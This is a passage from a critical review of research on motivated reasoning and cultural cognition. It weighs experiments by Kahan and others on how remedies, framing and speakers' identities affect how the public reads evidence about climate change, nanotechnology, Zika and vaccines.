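Both people also move toward what the scientist said. Allowing for the chance that he is a hack, he had a 70 percent chance of calling warming dangerous if it is and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. The owner's estimate therefore rises from 20 percent to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.24), or 37 percent, and her neighbor's rises from 80 to 90. But if the owner believes that this scientist would announce a danger whatever the facts, she has no reason to change her estimate. It stays at 20 percent while her neighbor's rises to 90, and the gap widens from 60 points to 70.

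James Druckman and Mary McGrath point out in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) that someone trying to be accurate and someone defending a favored conclusion can respond to a message in the same way, if the first person distrusts its source. Most studies can't distinguish between the two. The difference matters to communicators because a person who wants the truth but distrusts the messenger needs evidence she finds credible.

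Kahan replies in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* that people can use Bayes' rule to combine new evidence with old beliefs, but the rule doesn't determine how much weight the new evidence deserves. If they let their old beliefs set that weight, they may never find out that they were wrong. He thinks they should judge the scientist only on qualifications and methods.

This seems too strict as a general rule. Anyone would think less of a geologist who said the earth was flat. The rule is more convincing for the table of results, because the question was what the study showed, and the arithmetic is the same whatever the reader thinks about guns. But most people got the arithmetic wrong, and someone who isn't sure how to read a table may well guess that the study found what she already believes.

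Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tried to separate the two explanations in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021). In three studies, they measured people's prior beliefs about the facts and controlled for them statistically. Political identity still affected people's judgments, but the effect was no larger among more sophisticated thinkers. Stagnaro and colleagues also asked about prior beliefs, and controlling for them reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1.

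So prior beliefs, as these studies measured them, don't explain everything. But a few survey questions can't capture all that a person believes or which sources she has learned to distrust, and these unmeasured differences may account for some of the remaining 8 points. Identity may also have shaped the prior beliefs, in which case controlling for them hides some of the bias. The evidence favors a modest bias toward one's own side but doesn't establish how large it is.

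### Moving in the same direction

In a series of survey experiments reported in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock randomly assigned people to see persuasive information or not. Republicans and Democrats usually moved slightly in the direction of the information, and by similar amounts. So did people who had started out for and against a policy. If people mainly defended their group's position, unwelcome evidence should often have left them unmoved or pushed them further away.

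This is compatible with the experiment on experts. The firm owner in the example decided that the scientist was probably a hack and still became more worried about warming. People can disagree sharply about the quality of evidence while their beliefs shift in the same direction. Coppock's results also explain how two groups can learn from the same facts for years and remain just as far apart, since both groups shift by the same amount.

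The psychologist Sander van der Linden makes a related argument against Kahan. If people count as experts only those who agree with them, announcing that nearly all climate scientists agree should drive the two sides apart. Van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, says this prediction has largely failed. He defends a "gateway" model in which learning how far scientists agree makes people more convinced of climate change, which in turn makes them more willing to support action.

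Kahan disputed the evidence for this model in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017). He reanalyzed an experiment by van der Linden and others and found that people who read the consensus message didn't differ significantly from the comparison group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Van der Linden answers that the message influences these indirectly, through people's estimates of scientific agreement, and cites a large replication. Kahan's objection is strong against claims that consensus messages have large effects. But it doesn't support the prediction that these messages polarize people, since a message with no effect wouldn't polarize anyone.

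Van der Linden had earlier challenged the concept itself in *A Conceptual Critique of the Cultural Cognition Thesis*. Any such explanation may be circular. Several of the individualism items ask how far government should interfere in people's lives. If people who dislike interference also play down a risk that would call for it, the scales may have measured the same attitude twice.

Kahan's best defense comes from the 2012 survey. His typical hierarchical individualist was a Republican-leaning independent who called himself slightly conservative, yet the two cultural groups differed more in climate concern than party and ideology would predict even for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. The cultural scales therefore measure something that the usual political labels miss, but it could be a dislike of regulation rather than a need to belong.

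### What this leaves for tailoring to fix

Surveys have repeatedly found that worldviews and risk perceptions are correlated, and not only in the United States. In *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, Bellamy (2023) surveyed 1,773 British people about thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system could change abruptly or irreversibly. Egalitarians thought the world was more likely to cross them, and hierarchical individualists thought it less likely. Communicators can use such a correlation to predict which audiences will be skeptical, but it doesn't show whether values caused the skepticism, whether something else, such as family or a newspaper, shaped both, or whether people who became worried about the climate then came to favor regulation more.

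Experiments solve only part of this problem, because researchers can randomly assign the conclusion an expert supports but not a participant's worldview. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians also differ in what they have read and which institutions they trust, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of their values. A better test of Kahan's theory would hold the evidence constant and change what accepting it means for a participant's values. Value-matched messages are meant to do this.

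The size of the bias limits how much a message fitted to readers' values could achieve. By Stagnaro and colleagues' figures, if such a message helped readers of unwelcome data do as well as readers of welcome data, about 8 or 9 more in every hundred would read the data correctly. Yu and Opfer got a larger improvement without considering anyone's values. They drew each row of the table as a line divided into two colors, and accuracy rose from 43 to 56 percent, on the political and the neutral problem alike. The comparison is rough because the samples differed, but some errors that look like prejudice come from difficulty with fractions.

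When people doubt evidence because they distrust its source, proposing a remedy that better fits their values gives them no reason to trust the evidence. Communicators can also misjudge what an audience will like. Kahan expected geoengineering to appeal to hierarchical individualists. But in Bellamy's survey, egalitarians supported solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, more than people with hierarchical views did. If both sides already move a little toward sound evidence when they see it, a tailored message is useful only if it does better than the same evidence presented plainly.

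## Experiments that attach a different remedy or meaning to the same evidence

Researchers can get around the problem of different starting points by giving everyone the same evidence and randomly assigning the remedy or cultural meaning that comes with it. The groups then start with similar beliefs and values on average, so any difference in how they judge the evidence must come from the accompanying material.

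### Nuclear power or pollution limits

*The Second National Risk and Culture Study* (Kahan, Gastil and colleagues, 2007) drew on surveys and experiments involving about 5,000 Americans. In one experiment, people read scientific information about the existence, causes and consequences of global warming. Some were told that the solution was stricter regulation of pollution, and others that it was nuclear power, which Kahan expected individualists to find more agreeable.

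Kahan and Rejeski (2009) report in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that individualists who read about nuclear power were significantly more likely to credit the climate information than those who read about regulation. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Second National Risk & Culture Study*, a summary of the research, gives the same result for people with hierarchical values.

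Individualists who read the evidence with regulation as the remedy were also less likely to believe in dangerous, human-caused warming than individualists who had seen no scientific information. But the two groups differed in both the evidence and the remedy they saw, so we can't tell how individualists would have reacted to the evidence alone. We also can't tell from comparing the two remedies whether nuclear power attracted people to the evidence or regulation drove them away from it. Communicators need to know which, because if the problem is only that regulation drives people away, they can simply leave it out.

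### Four stories about nanotechnology

Most people already have an opinion about climate change, but nanotechnology let researchers study framing before opinions had formed. Kahan and Rejeski describe an experiment with 1,600 Americans, 85 percent of whom said they knew little or nothing about nanotechnology. In April 2008, each participant read one of four invented newspaper stories. Every story contained the same boxed text, which defined nanotechnology and gave a balanced account of its possible risks and benefits. Only the headline and the first and last paragraphs differed.

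One version emphasized consumer goods, which the researchers expected to please hierarchical individualists and put off egalitarian communitarians. Another emphasized cheaper government monitoring of industrial pollution, which they expected to have the opposite effect. A third, the "green-to-gold" story, was meant to please both groups by describing new markets for firms that clean up the environment. The last was about detecting chemical and biological weapons.

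Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed that nanotechnology would have large benefits, that it would have large risks, and that the benefits would outweigh the risks. The researchers combined the answers into a six-point scale, with higher scores meaning greater perceived risk relative to benefit. They singled out white men among the hierarchical individualists because earlier research had found this group unusually unconcerned about technological and environmental dangers.

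| Average perceived risk | Consumer goods | Pollution monitoring | Green-to-gold | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarians | 3.03 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| White male hierarchical individualists | 2.74 | 3.18 | 2.89 | 2.99 |

Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk 0.29 points higher than the white men did after the consumer story, but 0.17 points lower after the pollution story. The 0.17-point gap was not statistically significant, but the change between the two stories was. Nearly all of that change came from the white men. After the consumer story, 49 percent of them agreed that the risks were likely to be large, compared with 62 percent after the pollution story. Egalitarian communitarians stayed at about 60 percent.

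The pollution story brought the two groups' views together by making the relaxed group more worried. Whether that was an improvement depends on how dangerous nanotechnology is, and Kahan and Rejeski say nobody could yet have a strong view on that.

The green-to-gold story was the most ambitious of the four, and it worked as predicted for only one of the two groups. The researchers expected each group to see less risk than it did after the story that threatened its values. The white men did, scoring 2.89 compared with 3.18 after the pollution story. (Kahan and Rejeski write at one point that both groups' scores rose, but their table shows this fall.) Egalitarian communitarians' score rose slightly, from 3.03 after the consumer story to 3.14. The gap between the groups was 0.25, almost as wide as after the consumer story. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that mixing markets with environmental protection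 may not reassure both sides about nanotechnology, or that something in this particular story may have prevented the effect.

The national security story also failed to have the predicted effect. The researchers expected it to reassure people with hierarchical values and alarm individualists, but no such split appeared, and its readers saw more risk overall than readers of any other story. Kahan and Rejeski suspect that vivid dangers, such as a biological attack or arsenic in groundwater, made people anxious and that the anxiety spread to nanotechnology itself. This explanation is plausible, though they thought of it after seeing the results. If it is right, describing the dangers a technology can prevent may make the technology less attractive.

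The result also depends on which groups are compared. Hierarchical individualists as a whole, including women and people of other races, scored 3.00 after the consumer story, almost the same as the egalitarian communitarians' 3.03. The gap of 0.29 depends on 79 white men. The researchers had predicted that the effect would be strongest among white men, so they didn't choose this group after seeing the results. But a consumer story in a newspaper would reach other readers too.

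### Geoengineering, worked in full

The geoengineering study had larger samples, participants from two countries and a neutral comparison story. Kahan and colleagues used it to test their two-channel model against its rivals. They predicted that a story about geoengineering would leave people less divided over a climate study than a story about emissions limits would.

In the summer of 2011 the researchers recruited 1,500 adults in the United States and 1,500 in England, then dropped 171 who had finished in under six minutes, leaving 2,829. Everyone read one of the three news stories (on emissions limits, geoengineering or traffic lights), then the same extract from an invented journal, compiled from real scientific papers. The extract mentioned no policy and reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so the limits under discussion wouldn't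 prevent flooded coasts and severe droughts.

Participants rated how convincing the study was. They also said whether they thought its authors were biased, whether computer models like theirs were unreliable, and whether policymakers should wait for more research. The four answers made up a single score, measured in standard deviations. A second score covered beliefs and concern about climate change in general.

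The published regression coefficients make it possible to work out how divided people were after each story. Among readers of the emissions story, each standard deviation of hierarchy lowered the rating of the study by 0.54, and each standard deviation of individualism lowered it by 0.32. Take a hierarchical individualist who is one standard deviation above average on both scales, and an egalitarian communitarian who is one below on both. They are two standard deviations apart on each scale, so the predicted gap between their ratings is 2 × (0.54 + 0.32) = 1.72. The same calculation for the other stories, and for concern about the climate, gives these gaps:

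| Gap between the two groups, in standard deviations | Emissions limits | Traffic lights | Geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the climate study | 1.72 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Concern about climate change | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

As Kahan and colleagues had predicted, the gap in ratings of the study was significantly smaller after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story. But they acknowledge that it was not reliably smaller than after the story about traffic lights. More than half of the difference between the two climate stories arose because the gap was larger after the emissions story than after the traffic-light story. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a threatening remedy increases division than that a congenial remedy reduces it.

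Kahan and colleagues reply that real life has no control condition, because people learn about climate science while arguing about what to do. That is a good answer for a politician who has to propose something, but a scientist announcing a new measurement can often leave the remedy out. On these figures, that would work about as well as mentioning geoengineering.

The two groups moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, and the average rating hardly changed. Compared with the emissions story, the geoengineering story raised hierarchical individualists' rating of the study by 0.17 standard deviations and lowered egalitarian communitarians' rating by 0.20. These figures cover everyone in the upper or lower half of both scales, so the gap narrows less than it does in the table, which compares people with more extreme values. Kahan and colleagues welcome this as confirmation that both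 sides had been reacting defensively, and they credit the geoengineering readers with "a more open-minded quality of common engagement".

The numbers alone can't support that description. Egalitarian communitarians may have lowered their rating by 0.20 because they became less eager to believe a study that suited them, which would be a gain in fairness. They could equally have lowered it because they disliked the geoengineering story and let that affect their view of the study. If the study was sound, about half of the reduction in polarization came from people trusting sound evidence less.

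Overall concern about climate change was 0.13 standard deviations higher among people who read about geoengineering than among those who read about traffic lights. This counts against the worry that news of a technological fix makes the public complacent. But the effect is small, and concern among people who read the emissions story fell between the other two groups and didn't differ significantly from either. Reading any alarming climate news might raise concern as much.

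People moved hardly any closer together on how dangerous climate change is (second row of the table), and the differences between the three gaps were not significant. A hierarchical individualist could think somewhat better of one study without becoming more worried about climate change.

Nationality made a bigger difference than which story people read. By the same calculation, the gap in ratings was 2.46 among Americans who read about emissions limits and 1.88 among those who read about geoengineering. In England the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. The largest English gap was therefore less than half the smallest American one.

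### Was it really geoengineering?

Andy Skuce, who writes for the climate website Skeptical Science, noticed the difference between the countries when the study appeared in a journal in 2015. But his article, *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (Skuce, 2015), focused mainly on what the participants had read. The news story presented geoengineering as a sure success that would save businesses and consumers from the heavy cost of regulation, and it dismissed limits on emissions as wasteful and futile. Yet Kahan and colleagues describe their result as the effect of hearing about geoengineering as a "supplement" to cutting emissions.

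Real geoengineering proposals are much less appealing. Skuce cites a National Academy of Sciences estimate that taking carbon dioxide directly out of the air would cost $400 to $1,000 a tonne, far more than most ways of avoiding emissions. Reflecting sunlight would be cheap, but it would not stop the oceans becoming more acidic, and countries would have to agree on who controlled the temperature. Skuce guesses that hierarchical individualists would have been less keen if the story had mentioned taxes, global governance and reliance on a complicated climate model. He cites a poll in which people who denied that the earth was warming overwhelmingly expected that adding materials to the atmosphere would do more harm than good. Bellamy's British survey also gives reason to doubt that geoengineering appeals to hierarchical individualists.

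Despite this objection, an invented remedy can show that people judge a study partly by what they think will follow from it. But the experiment doesn't show that an accurate account of geoengineering, the only kind an honest communicator could use, would have the same effect. The optimistic tone may have affected the result. In later experiments, very optimistic descriptions of solar geoengineering have sometimes weakened support for cutting emissions, while balanced descriptions have mostly had little effect on it.

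The two climate stories differed in their pictures as well as their remedies. The emissions story had photographs of smokestacks and of Indian women under a banner reading "SAVE THE CLIMATE". The geoengineering story had drawings of carbon-removing machines in a mountain wilderness and a vessel spraying the clouds. Kahan and colleagues chose the pictures to strengthen each story's cultural meaning, but because both the pictures and the remedies differed, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the remedy. Skuce also found an apparent misprint in the emissions story, which called for a carbon dioxide level of 175 parts per million. He says this level would return the planet to the depths of an ice age. Any reader who noticed had good reason to distrust the scientists quoted in the story.

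*Disentanglement in a Contested Setting*, an undergraduate thesis at William & Mary (Giovanniello, 2020), later tested whether the geoengineering story still works when it also reminds people of the cultural conflict. Giovanniello added reminders of cultural positions to the story and showed it to a nationally representative sample of 1,180 US Republicans. On average, the reminders made no difference. Republicans with different worldviews responded differently to particular reminders, though not in a way that entirely fitted Kahan's theory.

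This is mildly encouraging, because in ordinary life a message about geoengineering would reach people alongside many such reminders. But it isn't a replication of the original finding, because a sample of only Republicans provides little evidence about the distance between opposing sides. The different reactions to different reminders would also need confirming in a new sample, since comparing several groups and several messages will produce some differences by chance.

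### Solution aversion

In a simpler comparison, Campbell and Kay had Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then evaluate a proposed policy. The policy relied on a carbon tax or other regulation for some participants, and on the free market, for example through new green technology, for others. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 22 percent of Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free market. The type of policy made no difference among Democrats.

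This effect looks much stronger than any in the geoengineering study. It also differs in that only the skeptical side changed its views. A message that did this outside the laboratory would raise average belief and narrow the gap between the parties.

Liberals also showed solution aversion, although the climate experiment alone might suggest that only conservatives do. In an experiment about violent home break-ins, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of these crimes when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws.

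Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) illustrates solution aversion with a medical diagnosis. A patient whose doctor prescribes a grueling year of treatment may insist on a second opinion, while a patient who only has to take a pill may do so without further questions. The comparison also shows how solution aversion could be mistaken for ordinary caution. Demanding more proof before agreeing to a painful treatment is sensible, because a mistaken diagnosis would do more harm, but it would be irrational to conclude that the illness was less likely because the treatment hurt. The Republicans in the experiment answered a question about how far temperatures would rise, and their answers should not have depended on the policy. But a person who answers a survey quickly may not separate whether a claim is true from whether it is well enough established to justify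 a tax.

The bigger problem is the small number of participants. The newspaper column describes them as "a large number", but Duke Today gives samples of 120 to 188 for the experiments. The researchers divided each sample between policies, and the percentages above are for Republicans only. If 20 Republicans read about each policy, the 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 28 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 61 points. Even with 40 Republicans per policy, the margin would be about 20 points. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

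The geoengineering study is the nearest large check on Campbell and Kay's result among these experiments, though it isn't a replication because it used a different remedy and different questions. If choosing a congenial remedy routinely changed the minds of a third of conservatives about warming, the gap in climate concern should have been noticeably smaller with the geoengineering story than with the emissions story. Among 2,829 people, it didn't differ significantly. Part of the discrepancy may be because Campbell and Kay asked about a specific figure that people had just read, which is easier to shift than a general attitude they have held for years. Even so, a campaigner would be unwise to expect a shift of anything like 33 points.

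### How a virus acquired political sides

The experiments so far mostly try to remove a threatening meaning from an issue or find a better one. In *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) instead tried adding a threatening meaning to an issue that didn't yet divide the public.

They had in mind the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines. Each protects against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer, and US health authorities recommended both for adolescents. Health agencies routinely added the hepatitis B vaccine to school requirements, and most parents first heard about it from their pediatrician. The manufacturer of the HPV vaccine instead campaigned for state legislatures to make it compulsory for girls, so many parents first heard about it through news coverage of a political fight. Dozens of states rejected the proposal during the same years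 that well over 90 percent of children were getting the hepatitis B vaccine. The comparison suggests that the hostile publicity was to blame, but only an experiment could show this, because the two vaccines reached the public in different years and in different ways.

Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause serious birth defects when it infects pregnant women. In the spring of 2016, 2,400 American adults read one of three versions of a news story, all with the same accurate information about the disease and how to avoid it. One version discussed only public health. Another opened with an invented environmental group warning that global warming could spread Zika, and the third with an invented anti-immigration group warning that illegal immigrants could. Both warnings used the angry language of real campaigners. The table shows how concerned readers were about Zika, in standard deviations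 from the average.

| Concern about Zika | Public health | Global warming | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarians | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Hierarchical individualists | −0.20 | −0.49 | 0.16 |

The global warming version widened the gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians from 0.45 to about 0.75, entirely by making the hierarchical individualists less worried than the plain story did. The immigration version reversed the two groups' positions.

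Zika was not an entirely neutral subject. The two groups in the table already differed by 0.45 after reading the plain health story, and Kahan and colleagues had expected that its readers might disagree about the value of public health measures. After the immigration story, the same two groups were only about 0.2 apart. But another gap opened, with hierarchical communitarians, who value both rank and collective responsibility, now 0.44 more concerned than egalitarian individualists, who value neither. A communicator who compared only the first two groups could report that the immigration story had reduced polarization.

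Unlike in most experiments described here, the researchers also checked whether people had learned the facts. Readers of the global warming and immigration versions scored 0.12 standard deviations lower on a 16-question test of knowledge about Zika. Some questions asked whether immigrants or global warming had already brought the virus to the United States, which the stories might have led people to believe whatever their values. But people were also more likely to accept other false statements when fear of Zika suited their side. Among those modestly above average in science comprehension, the chance of wrongly saying that Europe had a Zika outbreak was 27 percentage points higher when fear suited their side than when it threatened their side, compared with 4 points higher among people of average comprehension.

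Here, people who knew more science showed more bias, unlike in most repetitions of the skin-cream experiment. Fear of Zika made people more likely to accept one of the false statements, that infected people always notice symptoms soon afterwards. Believing this could put a pregnancy at risk, because someone might think that a partner who felt well couldn't pass on the virus.

The experiment divided people over how frightening Zika was, but it didn't change their support for policies against the disease. Most people already supported such policies strongly, which left little room for a story to change their views.

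Some of the change in concern may also have been reasonable. A person who thinks the climate isn't warming has no reason to expect warming to bring Zika to her town, and if a campaign group she distrusts raises the alarm, she may suspect that the danger is exaggerated. But neither reason easily explains why anyone would be more likely to imagine an outbreak in Europe.

### What the design isolates

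Random assignment rules out readers' different starting points as an explanation, but it doesn't show that people were protecting their place in a group. Every story that threatened a group's outlook also described something its members would personally oppose, so the results fit Campbell and Kay's explanation and Kahan's equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to keep the remedy the same and change what readers believe their friends think of it.

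A remedy can also be evidence about the people who propose it. Suppose the owner of the small firm reads that climate scientists want strict limits on industry. She might infer that climate scientists dislike industry and that their studies are biased against it. Kahan and colleagues guarded against this in the geoengineering study by stating that the scientists who called for action had no connection to those who did the research. A reader could still distrust the whole profession, and that distrust would concern the source, whether or not it was justified.

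The geoengineering and Zika experiments did not test whether the effects last, since people gave their answers in the same session in which they read the stories and heard no counterarguments. Outside the laboratory, a hierarchical individualist who becomes more receptive to a climate study because of geoengineering will soon hear someone she trusts say that the study is nonsense, and an egalitarian will hear that geoengineering is an excuse for the oil companies.

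Each experiment gave all participants evidence of the same quality, so none can show whether a remedy that fits people's values helps them tell sound studies from flawed ones or only makes them more willing to accept both.

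## Experiments that change who delivers the evidence

Readers of a news story about a new remedy can react to the remedy as well as to the evidence. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping an argument's wording the same and changing only who appears to make it. If people believe the argument from one professor and doubt it from another, the difference must come from the speaker. Kahan's proposal that experts with diverse values should vouch for evidence depends on this effect.

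### Four professors and a vaccine

*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2008) tested how changing who delivers the evidence affects opinions of the proposal to vaccinate all American schoolgirls against HPV. Kahan, Braman and colleagues expected people with hierarchical values to see the program as condoning teenage sex, and individualists to see it as interference in private decisions.

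In 2007 they recruited 1,538 American adults. One group of 254 gave their opinions without reading any arguments. Another 252 first read a short case for the program and a short case against it. The case for the program was that the vaccine protects against the forms of HPV responsible for 70 percent of the cancers the virus causes. The case against it was that the vaccine does nothing about the other 30 percent, and that vaccinated girls would feel safe and take more sexual risks.

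The remaining 1,032 people read the same two arguments, each beneath a photograph of an invented professor and a list of his books. The four professors were all white men, and the researchers had checked with other volunteers that each seemed to hold a different combination of values. The hierarchical individualist had written "The War on American Manhood" and "Why Big Government Doesn't Work", while the egalitarian communitarian's books included "People Before Profit!" The researchers randomly assigned one of 12 pairings, because each professor could argue either side against any of the others.

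Only about 86 people saw each pairing, too few to compare the cultural groups directly. The researchers instead treated the two worldview scales as a map and measured how far each participant was from each professor. Someone who was two units from the supporter and one unit from the opponent was one unit closer to the opponent. Each such unit raised the perceived risk of vaccination, relative to its benefits, by 0.19 on a four-point scale. From this the researchers estimated how the two most opposed groups would respond to different line-ups:

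| Perceived risk of vaccination | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without speakers | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each group's own expert takes the expected side | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Each group's own expert takes the unexpected side | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both experts equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

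The gap was widest when the hierarchical individualist argued against vaccination and the egalitarian communitarian argued for it. When the two swapped sides, the gap shrank to the size it had been among people who read no arguments. But both groups were still 0.55 points more worried than those people, because even balanced arguments had made everyone more worried about the vaccine. If the vaccine was as safe as the health authorities believed, the people who read no arguments judged its risk most accurately.

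*Cultural Cognition and Risk Communication*, a set of slides by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, reports that with the expected speakers, 47 percent of hierarchical individualists and 71 percent of egalitarian communitarians agreed that the vaccine was safe for young girls. With the unexpected speakers, the figures were 61 and 58 percent. Average agreement was about 59 percent in both cases, because about half of the convergence came from egalitarian communitarians losing confidence in the vaccine. However, the statistical model partly guarantees this symmetry by assuming that closeness to a speaker affects everyone equally, so one group may have moved more than the other.

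Kahan and colleagues would like the public to see people of diverse values on both sides of a debate, which the last row of the table is meant to represent. They don't recommend arranging for experts to take surprising sides, because nobody controls who says what in a public debate, and people who suspect manipulation may conclude that the promoted position is the weaker one.

That row is weaker support than it looks. The gap of 0.50 is clearly smaller than 0.83, but according to the slides, it didn't differ significantly from the gap when the arguments had no speakers at all. Also, no one saw a diverse panel. Each person saw two professors, and 0.50 is the estimate for a reader equally close to both. The groups without speakers also took part in an earlier wave of the study, so people weren't randomly assigned to see speakers or not. The experiment is good evidence that people divide more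 when the experts are split by camp, but it doesn't show that a mixed panel is better than leaving the experts' values out.

### The same professors on nanotechnology

Alongside their experiment with four news stories, Kahan and Rejeski report one that used the same four professors. About 1,600 Americans took part in the summer of 2007, and 92 percent of those in the first stage had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. The experiment used two arguments. One called for suspending nanotechnology's development until scientists had studied the risks, and the other called for continuing development while they studied them.

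When an egalitarian professor wanted to suspend nanotechnology development and a hierarchical one wanted to continue it, the readers who shared their values moved further apart. When the professors swapped positions, egalitarian readers became more positive about nanotechnology than hierarchical readers. This goes further than the HPV result, where the unexpected speakers closed the gap without clearly reversing it. The readers had formed their opinions of nanotechnology only a few minutes earlier, and such opinions are probably easier to overturn than opinions about teenage sex.

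The division between hierarchical and egalitarian readers essentially disappeared when hierarchical and egalitarian experts were equally likely to appear on either side. But the two groups also differed little among people who read the arguments without speakers, where egalitarians scored 3.70 for perceived risk on a six-point scale and people with hierarchical values scored 3.64. Individualists and communitarians differed more clearly when they read the arguments alone (3.57 against 3.76), and Kahan and Rejeski found relatively little division between them with a mixed line-up of experts.

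Both experiments put experts on each side of an open question. Neither tested Kahan's proposal for climate change, which is to have experts with diverse values vouch for the same evidence. Putting equal numbers of experts on both sides of a question that scientists have largely settled would give the public a false picture of the science.

### Republicans who accept climate science

Real politicians, unlike invented professors, have a history with the public. In *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), the political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs describe an experiment with 1,338 online participants. Everyone read an article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. Some also read a correction, which the researchers attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

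The Republican correction generally worked best. Among Republicans and independents, it raised ratings of how serious climate change is by as much as 15 percent more than the scientists' correction did. The Democratic correction had little effect. Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, or roughly 67 for each version of the article, so the exact size of the effect among Republicans is uncertain.

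Matching alone can't explain this result, because Democrats also agreed with climate science more when a Republican delivered the correction than when a Democrat did. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that a Republican who defends climate science is persuasive because doing so is rare and can hurt the speaker politically. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change.

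It can be reasonable to give such a speaker more weight. Suppose that a Democratic senator would endorse climate science 95 percent of the time if the evidence were strong and 90 percent of the time if it were weak, while a Republican would do so 30 and 10 percent of the time. Consider a reader, whatever her own politics, who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the evidence is strong. Hearing the Democrat's endorsement should raise that only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 percent, while hearing the Republican's should raise it to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or 75 percent.

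### Party leaders and Covid vaccines

In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021) tested how different speakers affected a decision that people were about to make, whether to get a Covid vaccine. They ran a preregistered experiment with 1,480 Republicans. Some saw prominent Republicans endorse the vaccine, including Donald Trump in a video of a speech. Others saw endorsements from Democrats or neutral material. Among the unvaccinated, intentions to get the vaccine were 5.7 percent higher after the Republican endorsement than after the neutral material, and 7.0 percent higher than after the Democratic one. The Democratic endorsement also made Republicans less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

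A real speech by Trump has its own wording, so the speaker was not the only difference here. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) compared videos of Trump and a public health expert, which also differed in more than the speaker. Among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters, those who watched Trump were 85 percent more likely than the comparison group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they would get vaccinated. The expert's facts had no significant effect, but the margin of error was so wide that the expert could have been as persuasive as Trump.

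Endorsements look riskier in a much larger project, *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which reports ten experiments from 2020 to 2022 with 85,191 Americans. In October 2020, the researchers described a possible vaccine to participants and named an endorser to some of them. Trump's endorsement lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 9 percentage points on average, because it discouraged Democrats and encouraged only strong Republicans. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, then a leading government infectious disease specialist, raised intentions by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

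By the spring of 2021, none of the eight endorsements tested, including Trump's, reliably raised vaccination intentions among people who were still unvaccinated. Joe Biden's endorsement lowered them by about 10 points and Barack Obama's by about 11, with no clear exception among unvaccinated Democrats. These results are hard to reconcile with the success of Trump's video in the smaller studies. A speech may persuade people when a name at the end of a description doesn't. The averages also include people from both parties, whereas the smaller studies recruited only Republicans or Trump voters.

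Plain information divided people less. Telling vaccinated people about an expected winter surge and the value of a booster raised their intention to get one by 8 points, with similar increases in both parties. But three of the five information experiments found no significant effect. Baxter-King and colleagues did not preregister their analyses, but the contrast matters for public campaigns. A Republican endorsement may help if it reaches only Republicans, but on national television it could put off more people than it persuades.

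### A Christian scientist

Religious identity allowed a cleaner comparison, because the same man could deliver nearly the same message with or without mention of his faith. In *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, Chu, Pink and Willer (2021) recruited 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians who were at least moderately religious. All participants watched Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, answer questions about Covid vaccines, and read an essay about doctors' support for vaccination. For half the participants, the material also identified Collins as a Christian, showed him declaring his trust in Jesus, and said that many medical experts are people of faith.

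On 100-point scales, the religious version raised the belief that Collins shared the participant's values by 14.2 points and trust in him by 8.4 points. It raised the intention to get vaccinated by only 1.45 points, with a margin of error from 0.16 to 2.73. The effects were larger among more religious people. Since the experiment was preregistered and changed little besides religious identity, it is strong evidence that a shared identity builds trust, but it also shows that this trust may have little effect on what people plan to do.

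### Does the speaker help the argument or replace it?

A speaker who shares the listener's values could help in two ways. The listener may become less defensive and consider the argument fairly, or she may agree because someone like her does, with little regard for the argument. Kahan wants the first effect, but the second can produce the same survey answers.

Kahan and Rejeski argue that when experts' values no longer predict their positions, people can't just follow the expert who resembles them, so they will pay more attention to what is said. But they also suggest that readers assumed the expert they identified with knew more than the readers did, or took his opinion as a sign of what people like them think. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how or why shared values made a speaker more credible in the HPV experiment.

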